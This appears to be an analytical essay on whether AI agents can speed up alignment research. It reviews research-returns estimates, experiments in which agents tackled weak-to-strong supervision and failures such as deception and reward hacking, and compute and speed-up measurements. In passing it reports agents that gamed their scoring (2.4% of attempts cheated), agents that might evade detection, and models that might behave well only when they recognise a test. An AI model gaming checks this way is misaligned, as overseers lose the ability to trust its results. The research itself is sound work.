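In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked the diversity of whole disciplines from 2015 to 2025 by measuring how much the terminology of random pairs of papers overlapped. Diversity hardly changed in physics and mathematics. It fell steadily in computer science, but the decline began years before ChatGPT, as researchers converged on deep learning. Health and life sciences seemed to narrow faster after 2022, but most of the apparent narrowing disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases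 about matters such as licensing and authors' contributions.

More capable AI could have a different effect. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises two theoretical models by the economist Joshua Gans, in which AI fills gaps between things people already know. Weak or moderate AI makes familiar topics easier to study, so scientists do more incremental research. Only sufficiently capable AI leads them to attempt more novel work. These predictions rest on the models' assumptions, and it is unclear whether today's agents are capable enough to have the second effect. In alignment, the equivalent of a data-rich topic is a fault that already has a good benchmark, such as sycophancy. If agents follow the pattern in the natural sciences, they will concentrate on those faults and neglect the ones that nobody can yet measure.

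### Estimates from software and machine learning

Alignment researchers mostly write software and train models, so other kinds of software research may be a better guide than corn or the American economy. Erdil and colleagues estimated the "returns to research effort", λ/(1 − φ), for five kinds of software research. These returns are the percentage growth in efficiency that each 1% of growth in research effort can sustain in the long run.

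| Field | Estimated return | Uncertainty | Growth in efficiency divided by growth in effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Logic solvers | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 | 4.2 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 | 1.5 |
| US economy, for comparison | 0.25 | standard error 0.06 | 0.27 |

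(The ranges are 90% intervals. The estimate for the US economy assumes that effort has some positive effect.)

The chess estimate uses 255 measurements of the program's strength between 2013 and 2024, which Erdil and colleagues converted into the amount of computing needed for a given level of play. They then fitted a version of the idea production function that allows for sudden jumps, because adopting a small neural network in 2020 had caused a large one. Dividing the two growth rates, 55% by 23%, gives an estimate almost three times as high, but this method is reliable only under special conditions, such as when effort and efficiency have both grown steadily for a long time. The fitted estimate is better, but it could still be biased if people test more changes whenever progress looks promising.

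For the other four software fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one measurement of progress per field, an average doubling time, which ranged from nine months for computer vision to about six years for linear programming. They measured effort by counting authors. One measurement can't determine three unknowns, so they began with a very broad guess for the return, from about 0.03 to 38, and calculated how far the measurement narrowed it. The resulting intervals are much narrower, but they are valid only if the equation and the count of authors are right.

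*GATE* summarises these results as a return "on the order of 1.25", which is a round number rather than a calculated average (the median of the five is 1.4). It combines this with a λ of 0.4, close to the chess estimate, to get a β of 0.4/1.25 = 0.32, and allows for about a tenfold error in that figure. The 1.25 applies to research labour, not to spending. *GATE* measures research effort in dollars and assumes that 1% more spending buys only 0.35% more research labour, so it cuts λ to 0.14. The return to spending is then 0.14/0.32, or about 0.44.

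The difference between 0.83 and 1.25 is critical for capabilities research because self-sustaining acceleration requires a return above 1. For a fixed alignment goal, λ is more useful. The chess value of 0.39 is the only estimate here with enough data to be informative, and it comes from people improving one program.

### Whether alignment is still an early-stage field

None of these estimates covers alignment research. A similar estimate would need at least four measurements of progress at different dates, in a unit that stayed meaningful as models changed, and a record of research effort over the same period. Research effort would also be hard to define. Erdil and colleagues point out that in a new field, a narrow count of researchers can grow much faster than a broad one because it starts from so few people. If some measure of alignment progress grew by 20% a year, while the number of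 self-described alignment researchers grew by 40% and the number of people doing any relevant machine learning grew by 10%, dividing the growth in progress by the growth in researchers would give a return of 0.5 with the narrow count and 2 with the broad one.

Without a measurement, the hopeful argument depends on the field being young. Alignment researchers have more ideas than people to try them, as Wen and colleagues reported of their own work, and some of those untested ideas would probably succeed easily. Chu and Evans's *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* also raises the possibility that small, new fields explore many directions before settling on a few. If so, agents joining alignment research now would find it more open to new ideas than an old field.

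Being young may not be enough to give a field high returns, though. Linear programming dates from the 1940s, yet its interval in the table of returns overlaps almost entirely with that of reinforcement learning. Logic solvers, which are not new either, have the highest estimated return. All five software fields have higher estimated returns than the American economy, so being software may help more than being young. Alignment is also larger than it looks, because its researchers share conferences and readers with the rest of machine learning. One leading conference, ICLR, received 7,243 submissions in 2024.

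A more worrying possibility is that the problem itself grows. A more capable model may behave well in tests because it recognises them, or produce work that people can't judge, and a remedy that worked on its predecessor may fail. Alston and Pardey described something similar in wheat, where breeders must keep replacing varieties as pests evolve. We can represent this by adding a term to the idea production function:

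dA/dt = θ · A^φ · R^λ − δ · A

Here δ (delta) is the share of alignment knowledge that stops applying each year. To keep A from falling, researchers must discover at least δ · A of new knowledge annually. If faster capabilities research doubled δ, the effort needed to keep A level would rise by a factor of 2^(1/λ), which is 2 if λ is 1, 4 if λ is 0.5, and nearly 6 at the chess value of 0.39. Duplication is therefore a much bigger problem when knowledge keeps going out of date than when the goal is fixed and duplication only slows progress.

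No one knows how large δ is, and it could be small. A team whose remedy stops working can often reuse its tests and code on the next model, and better models may lose some faults without special research, for instance because they understand instructions more reliably. A laboratory could estimate δ by giving the same group of agents the same alignment problem on several successive generations of models and counting the agent-hours they need to reach the same result. If the count rose steeply from one generation to the next, the youth of the field would be little reason for optimism.

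## Finding ideas: AI agents tested as alignment researchers

Researchers can now test whether alignment research is short of ideas. They give AI agents a problem, let them propose and try solutions, and compare the results with what people achieve. Anthropic published two large experiments of this kind in 2026. Both used outcome-gradable tasks, which are research tasks whose success a computer can score. Such experiments are much harder to run on fuzzy tasks, where competent judges may disagree about what counts as success.

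### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

Wen and colleagues gave their agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which is how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. They chose it because people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. The weak teacher makes mistakes, and a student that copies every answer will learn them too. A good method gets the student to use what it already knows, so that it ends up better than its teacher.

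In the main test, the models had to judge which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the student had 4 billion. The measure of success was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score if trained on correct answers − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if it had trained on correct answers. A method that gets the student to 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

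Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours, which cost roughly $18,000 including computing, or about $22 an hour.

The agents were not obviously cheaper than human researchers. If the two researchers each worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours, which would cost $16,800 at the $150 an hour that human researchers earned in Anthropic's second experiment. For similar money, the agents worked about seven times as many hours and got a much better result.

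The human score is a modest standard, though, since it came from two people tuning known methods for a week. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts to the test that measured their success, so the 0.97 probably includes some luck. Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem. According to Anthropic's summary of the experiment, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team detected and disqualified those entries.

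Agents succeeded with many approaches that the researchers had expected to fail. Anthropic suggests that making many attempts might compensate for a lack of "research taste", the ability to tell in advance which ideas will work. Suppose that one in five of an experienced researcher's ideas works, but only one in fifty of an agent's. The agent then needs ten times as many attempts for each success. That is practical when a training run takes less than two hours, as it did here, but not when it takes weeks. Taste is valuable largely because it reduces the number of experiments needed. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of this ability, points out that a researcher who can accurately predict an experiment's outcome does not need to run it.

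### Different starting points

In the main experiment, people gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. For example, they suggested that one agent use tools for studying a model's internals and that another change how much weight each training example received. In a second run, nine agents started without these suggestions. They soon settled on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Their final PGR was below 0.7, almost triple the human baseline.

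The same number of agents, with the same tools, therefore achieved much more when people steered them toward different ideas. Duplicated work lowers λ in the idea production function, and a few words to each agent seem to have prevented much of it here. But Wen and colleagues ran only one team of nine in each condition, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

In preliminary trials, the agents made much less progress with more specific suggestions. The team had Claude write a large pool of detailed ideas before any experiments began, but the ideas clustered around a few approaches, and many that sounded sensible did not work. Agents that had to develop their own ideas could change course after an early bad result.

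### Whether the discoveries worked elsewhere

Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' best methods on new tasks, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, about double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the coding results worse. It relied on the strong model's judgement before any training, and that judgement was much weaker for code.

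Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The best version improved the score by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's summary calls this method the agents' most effective, but it had scored 0.78 on the original task, where another method reached 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect that the way they asked the model for its judgements was too simple. The result shows that a high score on small models can fail to carry over, though one failed trial does not show that such methods are useless to a developer.

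### Ten common faults

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, give the full account of the experiments on sycophancy and jailbreaks by Yueh-Han and colleagues. (The team is the same; its lead researcher is Chen Yueh-Han.) They studied ten alignment failures:

- sycophancy
- jailbreaks
- deception
- power seeking
- social bias
- privacy violations
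- concealing uncertainty
- hallucination, or making claims that a source does not support
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in material the model is processing
- reward hacking, or exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants

For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Four other agents first surveyed the literature. The five then had up to 48 hours, and each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. They were not allowed to train the model on a stronger model's answers or on benchmark data, so any improvement had to come from the method.

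Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed, then took the geometric mean across benchmarks. This favors methods that help on every benchmark. If a method closes 60%, 60% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 42% but the geometric mean is 26%.

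The agents improved the score for all ten failures, with the best method closing 82% of the gap for deception and 26% for sycophancy. For every failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The chosen methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also made the model safer in nearly every comparison in conversations simulated by Petri. The Petri results are the cleaner test because the team had used the unseen benchmark to choose which methods to examine further.

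All ten reported methods lowered the model's instruction-following scores, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. A separate check rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but it could reliably detect only large losses. The gains also depended on having several benchmarks. When a team worked against just one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a related one, and it did worse than no training on another.

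Agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Chen and colleagues excluded these attempts, and none was among the methods they reported. They warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that other agents might.

### Diminishing returns within a single search

The agents' progress slowed within each run, much as progress has slowed in older sciences. On average, they reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run.

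Progress also slowed in two longer trials. In one, twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. Their best score was 11.2 after two hours, 17.1 after a day and 21.6 at the end of the week, so more than half of the gain came in the first two hours. In the other, on a model with 72 billion parameters, the best result came about halfway through the week, and none of the next 112 submissions beat it.

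The agents may have used up the easy ideas, but the limits of the task could also explain the slowdown. Some submissions scored much higher, up to 48.0 on the smaller model, but the team rejected them because these methods made the model refuse harmless requests. It was harder to find a method that improved safety without this side effect than one that only raised the safety score.

### The comparison with experienced researchers

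Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people, who had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to write each proposal, and their ideas covered seven of the failures. The team then carried out the proposals as written.

For all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. For three of the failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. But the score is a geometric mean, so an idea scores zero if it fails to help on even one benchmark. A researcher who had seen that result after half an hour of training could have tried to fix the problem, but only the agents had this chance, and they had it many times.

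The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150, and luck tends to inflate the highest of many noisy scores. Suppose 150 methods are equally good, and chance moves each score by a standard deviation of 3 points. The best score will then be about 8 points too high on average. With four methods, roughly the number of human ideas per failure, it will be about 3 points too high. The real methods were not equally good, so the actual bias may be smaller, but it still favours the agents.

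Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. The result shows that agents with many attempts can beat people with one attempt, but not who has better ideas. To find that out, researchers would have to give people the same processors and the same 48 hours to revise their work. The strongest alignment researchers might also do better than the people in this sample.

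### Whether human direction helps

The same human proposals gave agents no benefit as starting points, in a comparison of 30 runs with a human idea and 30 without. All the agents had read the same literature, much of it by people, so the experiment tested only whether they also needed a person to choose the first idea.

Giving each agent a different human idea did not help either. In an experiment on jailbreaks, the researchers sorted methods into eight families and measured how evenly the agents' proposals were spread across them. Agents with five different human ideas started with a spread equivalent to using 3.7 families equally, compared with 2.8 for agents that shared one idea. That advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the runs, all the teams had narrowed to the equivalent of 1.3 families, and the teams with no human ideas finished slightly ahead.

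This seems to conflict with the large benefit that Wen and colleagues found from assigning different directions. One possible reason is that the ten failures already had published remedies that worked fairly well, so agents did not need to explore widely. Their scores kept rising even though the variety of their ideas stayed roughly flat. Weak-to-strong supervision was a more open problem, and the obvious approaches left much more room for improvement. The later study also used a newer model, and its agents began with a literature review. No one has varied these conditions one at a time, so we can't tell which mattered.

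Sharing results may be more useful than sharing a human starting point. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where agents posted their findings, the best sycophancy score after 150 methods was 17% rather than 23%. But they ran each condition only once, and scores varied considerably when they repeated runs.

### Familiar ideas, carefully combined

Most of the agents' methods built on well-known techniques. For power seeking, 95% of their proposals used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. On deception, the best agent and the best human researcher independently came up with the same basic method, which was to have the model answer questions without any pressure to lie, then train it to give the same answers under pressure. The agent's main addition was to pair false statements with true ones in otherwise identical prompts, so that the model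 would learn to respond to whether a statement was true instead of contradicting whatever it read.

The choice of technique still mattered. Agents working on sycophancy closed at most 6% of the gap when they could only train the model to imitate example answers, compared with 26% when they could choose their technique freely.

Agents can produce less familiar ideas when predictable ones are rejected. For sycophancy and power seeking, Chen and colleagues ran extra trials in which an AI judge rejected any proposal that an expert might predict from the literature. On a scale from 1 to 100, the novelty of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for human ideas. The more novel methods did at least as well on the benchmarks. But in Petri's conversations, the novel method was much safer than the usual one for power seeking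 and less safe for sycophancy.

### A trial on a model close to release

In most of these experiments, a strong agent corrected a much weaker model. Developers will want current models to help align stronger successors. Chen and colleagues tried this by having Claude Sonnet 5 help align an early checkpoint (a saved, partly trained version) of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The checkpoint had received some alignment-related training but lacked most of the training that Anthropic gave the released model.

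The agent tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. It could create training examples but not change the training method. Its best solution used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on a Petri audit covering all ten failures, while the released model scored 72%.

This result is more encouraging than the earlier trial on Sonnet 4, perhaps because the agent worked directly on the model it was trying to improve instead of transferring a method from small models. But the agent was optimising the audit that produced its final score. Anthropic's full training presumably served many purposes that the audit did not measure, so the 7-point difference understates how much work remained. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They expect slower progress on failures that appear only over days of work, since each test would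 take longer.

### What happens when people carry out AI ideas

Before agents could run their own experiments, researchers usually compared AI and human ideas by asking experts to rate proposals. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether the ratings changed after researchers carried out the ideas. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from a person or from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without revealing its source. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running experiments and writing a short paper, which other experts then reviewed. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 10.

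| | Overall, proposal | Overall, finished project | Excitement, proposal | Excitement, finished project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas (19) | 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| AI ideas (24) | 5.4 | 3.4 | 5.7 | 3.9 |

Reviewers rated the AI ideas higher than the human ones as proposals, but the AI ideas' ratings fell much further once people tried them. Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that a method would work, while those who reviewed the finished projects could see the results. The final difference between human and AI ideas was not statistically significant when each idea counted once. The AI model was also far weaker than current ones, and all the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models. The finding that even experts are poor at judging untested research ideas is more likely to last.

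That makes newer comparisons of proposals hard to interpret. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), reviewers who did not know the source rated AI proposals lower than published papers on most measures. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) found no significant difference in expert ratings of quality between proposals people developed with AI and proposals people developed with another person. Neither result shows which proposals would have succeeded.

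In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026), AI models both proposed ideas and carried them out on two problems with clear scores. The first was to improve a small model's mathematics through further training. In ten rounds of search, AI raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% reached by the best student in a Stanford graduate class. The second was to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. AI reduced the time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human entry on a public leaderboard took only 2.1 minutes.

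Whether AI outperforms people therefore depends heavily on how much effort the people have made. AI beat one-shot proposals, a week of tuning and a class assignment, but fell far short of the leaderboard record. Those models date from 2025, and current ones might come much closer to the record. Even so, comparing an agent with people who spent a few hours or days on a problem gives little evidence of how it would compare with a research community that has worked on one for years.

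### A narrower range of ideas

Duplicated work will be a bigger problem if models favour the same kinds of idea. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) gave nine models the earlier work behind 11,683 published papers and asked for a new idea each time. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas were motivated by a need to connect separate lines of research, compared with 12% of the ideas in the papers. People more often set out to explain something, measure it or find where it fails, all of which matter in alignment research.

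*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) compared 219,655 AI ideas with human papers in the same research areas and found a smaller difference. On a map of meaning like the one Hao and colleagues used, the AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out than the human papers. They also stayed closer to the papers the agents had started from than later human work did. Most of the five models were small, but GPT-5.4, the only commercial one, produced the narrowest range of ideas.

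Both studies compare unfiltered AI output with published papers, which authors and usually reviewers had already selected. Researchers' unfiltered ideas might also look more repetitive than their published papers. It is also unclear whether agents should imitate the human range of ideas. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) found that agents often identified the same broad problem as a human paper but rarely the same gap, motivation or method. Only an experiment would show whether a different method is worse than the human one or a useful alternative.

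### Deciding what to measure

People chose the problem and the tests in both of Anthropic's experiments. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) at Meta's AI laboratory FAIR gave that part of the work to an agent. They asked it to create a difficult but fair benchmark for AI research agents and revise it over ten rounds. They then varied how much direction a person gave it.

Without any direction, the agent produced a benchmark on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100, which was too easy to reveal much about strong models. In another trial, a person asked the agent in one sentence to test whether AI can judge if an author's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism. Opus 5 scored 83 on the resulting benchmark. When the person also wrote a detailed specification and selected the source material, the score fell to 66. Detailed direction improved a second benchmark less. That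 benchmark was about avoiding research ideas that had already failed, and the score fell from 91 with one sentence of direction to 84 with detailed direction.

The experiment was small, with only ten tasks per benchmark and a single run without human direction, in which the agent also chose the topic. AI judges decided whether the benchmarks were valid. Li and colleagues expect the need for human direction to change as models improve. Still, comparing the experiment with Chen and colleagues' results suggests that agents are much less reliable at deciding what to test than at finding methods. Once people have built good tests, agents can find methods cheaply and do not seem to need a person's idea to start from.

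In alignment, this leaves too few ideas about which failures to look for. Chen and colleagues propose training a model to predict the failures of each new generation of AI from how developers trained it and how earlier generations failed. Researchers could test these predictions on existing generations, which would make part of this fuzzy task outcome-gradable.

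## Running experiments: compute and time

Agents can propose training methods much faster than a laboratory can try them, and both the agents and the trials need processors. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of agent computing a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record that month. OpenAI notes that the rise accompanied greater use of agents, but also that the company had far more processors than in 2025, so it is hard to know how much the agents contributed.

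One episode suggests that experiments were waiting for processors. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its newest class of models, for security reasons. In the following week, the processors allocated to Astra for one kind of training fell by 59%, but researchers almost immediately used the freed processors for other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

Time is a separate limit that more processors don't always remove. If a test consists of watching an agent work for three days, a researcher who needs the result to plan the next test has to wait three days.

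### How easily labour replaces computing power

More labour can partly make up for scarce processors, for example when researchers drop weak ideas early or learn from small runs instead of large ones. How much it can compensate depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate from what AI companies bought. Their data cover 27 firm-years (one company in one year) from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

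They assume that each company bought the cheapest mix of staff and computing power for the research it wanted to do. Over the decade computing power became much cheaper relative to wages. If the two inputs replace each other easily, companies should have shifted heavily toward computing power, and if they don't, the mix should have changed little. The equation is

ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/r)

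where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of computing power. The slope of the fitted line is the estimate of σ.

The baseline estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. This means that when wages doubled relative to the price of compute, companies used about six times as much compute per employee. With a σ that high, labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If the two inputs have equal weights and compute stays fixed, ten times the labour gives 4.6 times the research effort, and a hundred times the labour gives about 35 times.

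But if a finding has to hold up in models close to the largest in existence, a researcher needs experiments of nearly that size, and these take more compute as the models grow. The number of such experiments a company can run may therefore be a better measure than its total compute. Whitfill and Wu also estimated a version of their model that uses this number as the second input, calculated as the company's research compute divided by the compute it uses for training. More efficient algorithms don't raise the number, because they increase effective research compute and effective training compute by the same proportion.

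In the version that counts near-frontier experiments, the estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the standard error is 0.18, so the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour adds nothing unless the number of experiments also rises. The same purchases support the opposite conclusion when the input is measured as computing power, because computing power had become cheaper relative to wages while near-frontier experiments had become more expensive.

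| Data used | σ, labour and computing power | σ, labour and near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 firm-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| From 2020 on | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

In the last row, the baseline estimate of σ is 0.89. A value below 1 in principle caps what labour can achieve, but the cap would hardly matter in practice because, with equal weights, it is more than 300 times the starting level of research effort. The estimate is also too imprecise to distinguish from 1.

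The bigger problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute for most companies and years. The Information, a technology publication, had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. They concede that this could distort both estimates, and that the one for near-frontier experiments "could be badly wrong". With a fixed ratio, every company could have run exactly the same number of near-frontier experiments in 2014 as in 2024. The analysis is supposed to show how companies traded experiments against people, but the number of experiments never changes. Training compute is also on both sides of the equation, which probably helps explain why this version fits the data so closely (an R² of 0.98).

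The baseline may still be wrong. Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw computing power were the correct input, adjusting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but the adjustment lowered it from 2.58 to about zero. The data also end before AI agents did much research. The paper is most useful for showing that the disagreement is about how well small experiments predict large ones. If a run at a thousandth of frontier size is informative enough, a company can run a thousand times as many experiments with the same compute.

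### Forecasts that leave experiments out

In an October 2026 paper, Tadepalli examines whether AI research could keep accelerating with no additional people or processors. The model requires that AI take over tasks fast enough and that the cost of running it fall fast enough. Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return that must exceed 1.

For the share of tasks, the return is 3.45, though the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. Tadepalli inferred this return from the length of the software tasks that models can complete, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. For running costs, the return is 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52), because efficiency has grown slightly faster than research staff. Published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of more than ten. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulated cases, but Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability.

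The model counts the compute that runs the AI researchers but not the compute that runs their experiments, as Tadepalli says. The 49% therefore applies to a case in which the AI researchers can always test their ideas. If experiments hold research back, the share should be lower. But the model also leaves out AI with better judgement than any human about which experiments to run, which would reduce the number needed. It doesn't cover fully automated research either, because people always keep some of the tasks.

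### Measured speed-ups

Measurements of how much AI has sped up AI research cover single tasks, researchers or whole laboratories, and these measurements are easy to confuse.

The best-controlled evidence on single tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Experienced open-source developers chose their own tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In a second trial, which began that August, METR (2026) found that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits. These are speed-ups of 1.22x and 1.04x, and both confidence intervals include no effect.

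METR considers the newer figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken. The tools are also now a year old. The trial may mainly show that this kind of experiment stops working once people depend on the tool being tested.

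Surveys avoid that problem but have a worse one, which is that respondents may overestimate how much AI helps them. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI made their work 2 times as valuable in March 2026 and, in retrospect, 1.3 times as valuable a year earlier. The randomised trial from about a year earlier had found that AI slowed participants down, although it studied different people. METR's own staff, who knew about this gap between estimated and measured effects, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

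Output counts need interpretation too. In a July note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) calculated that if coding used to take half of a researcher's time, producing eight times as much code would make the researcher about 2.8 times as productive (the square root of 8). The estimate falls to 2.3 to 2.7 times if AI helps most with unimportant code. Part of the increase may also just be wordier code.

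None of this measures the speed-up of research as a whole, because researchers also need processors. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post about one of Anthropic's Claude models, estimated in April that making labour four times as fast would make AI progress only 1.75 times as fast. The author guessed that labour had actually become about 1.55 times as fast.

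By autumn, one outside assessment found more than that. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, looking at internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models in the analysis. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

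Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

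That share is where experiments come back in. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that training compute is only part of what a laboratory buys. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had every reason to give them proportionally more processors for experiments, and allowing for this brings AI's share below 50%. Tadepalli illustrates the point with an equation from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

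software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

To double progress through labour alone, AI would have to make labour about 3.5 times as productive, which is well above most of the estimates for researchers. If research compute also doubles, doubling labour is enough. In the equation, σ is 1, which is between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, but Tadepalli's conclusion doesn't depend on the equation's exact form.

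For a forecast, it matters a lot whether a speedup comes from AI's labour or from additional processors, even if Anthropic bought the processors because of AI. Under this equation, doubling the productivity of a team's labour without adding processors speeds the team up by a factor of only 1.46. An alignment team that gets agents but no additional processors would be in that position.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also credits AI with speeding up the laboratory's work. In an interview at the end of November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The term here covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much weaker than AI that builds them alone. His account is also weaker evidence than a measurement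 of the speedup would be.

A laboratory's pace of progress can also understate AI's contribution. If AI research is like the fields that Bloom and colleagues studied, steady progress takes ever more research effort, and AI may now supply a good part of the increase. A laboratory making steady progress might therefore have slowed down without AI.

### Which alignment experiments are slow

These measurements all concern AI research in general or software work, and METR's assessment of Anthropic covers only well-specified tasks. It helps to look at what alignment experiments require.

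Many alignment experiments require very little computing power. In the study by Chen and colleagues, half-hour training runs for roughly 150 methods took about 75 processor-hours per alignment failure, or about three days on a single processor. Computing power hardly limits work of this kind, even for a university group.

Experiments on frontier models take more compute, but not as much more as Whitfill and Wu's version with near-frontier experiments might suggest. Improving how a large model is first trained may require training another one, whereas an alignment researcher can often adjust an existing model. When Claude Sonnet 5 worked on the early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, it got through a solution roughly every 70 minutes. Chen and colleagues had kept the trials short by letting it change only the training examples.

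Automation speeds up research less when the failures being studied take a long time to appear. For example, an agent might behave well for an hour and start hiding its mistakes on the second day of a project. Suppose a researcher needs four days to design and code a remedy, and agents do the same work instantly. If the test takes half an hour, each round shrinks from about four days to half an hour, which is nearly 200 times as fast. If the test takes three days, each round shrinks from seven days to three, which is 2.3 times as fast.

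More processors would help only partly. Five agents trying 150 methods between them go through about 30 rounds each, which takes three months at three days a round. A laboratory could test all 150 at once and finish in three days, but then no agent could learn from another's results. Much of the agents' success came from revising methods after seeing how they scored.

Testing for rare failures requires many runs as well as long ones. To be 95% confident that a model misbehaves in fewer than one in 1,000 runs, a tester has to see about 3,000 runs without a failure. This is cheap when each run is a short conversation. If each run takes an agent three days, testing one version of one remedy takes about 9,000 agent-days. A laboratory can do the runs in parallel, but it would still have to pay for them all.

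Chen and colleagues conclude from this that alignment may progress more slowly than capabilities, "where feedback is easier to obtain", though they don't expect alignment progress to stop. OpenAI also writes that it cannot assume alignment will keep pace.

Capabilities experiments can also be slow, since testing agents meant to work for days takes days. But a capabilities researcher learns something from nearly every run, because it shows whether the agent got further than the last version. In a search for rare misbehaviour, almost every run looks fine and gives little evidence about whether a remedy works. Small models are also less useful for studying some alignment failures. A capabilities researcher can often try a change on a small model and see a small gain, but a failure that depends on abilities only the largest models have will not appear in a small one at all. The argument that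 experiments hold back alignment research more than capabilities research is therefore convincing for failures that are rare, slow to appear or confined to frontier models. It is weak for sycophancy and the other faults that agents have already learned to reduce. Nobody knows how much of the remaining risk comes from each kind of failure.

### Predicting results before running experiments

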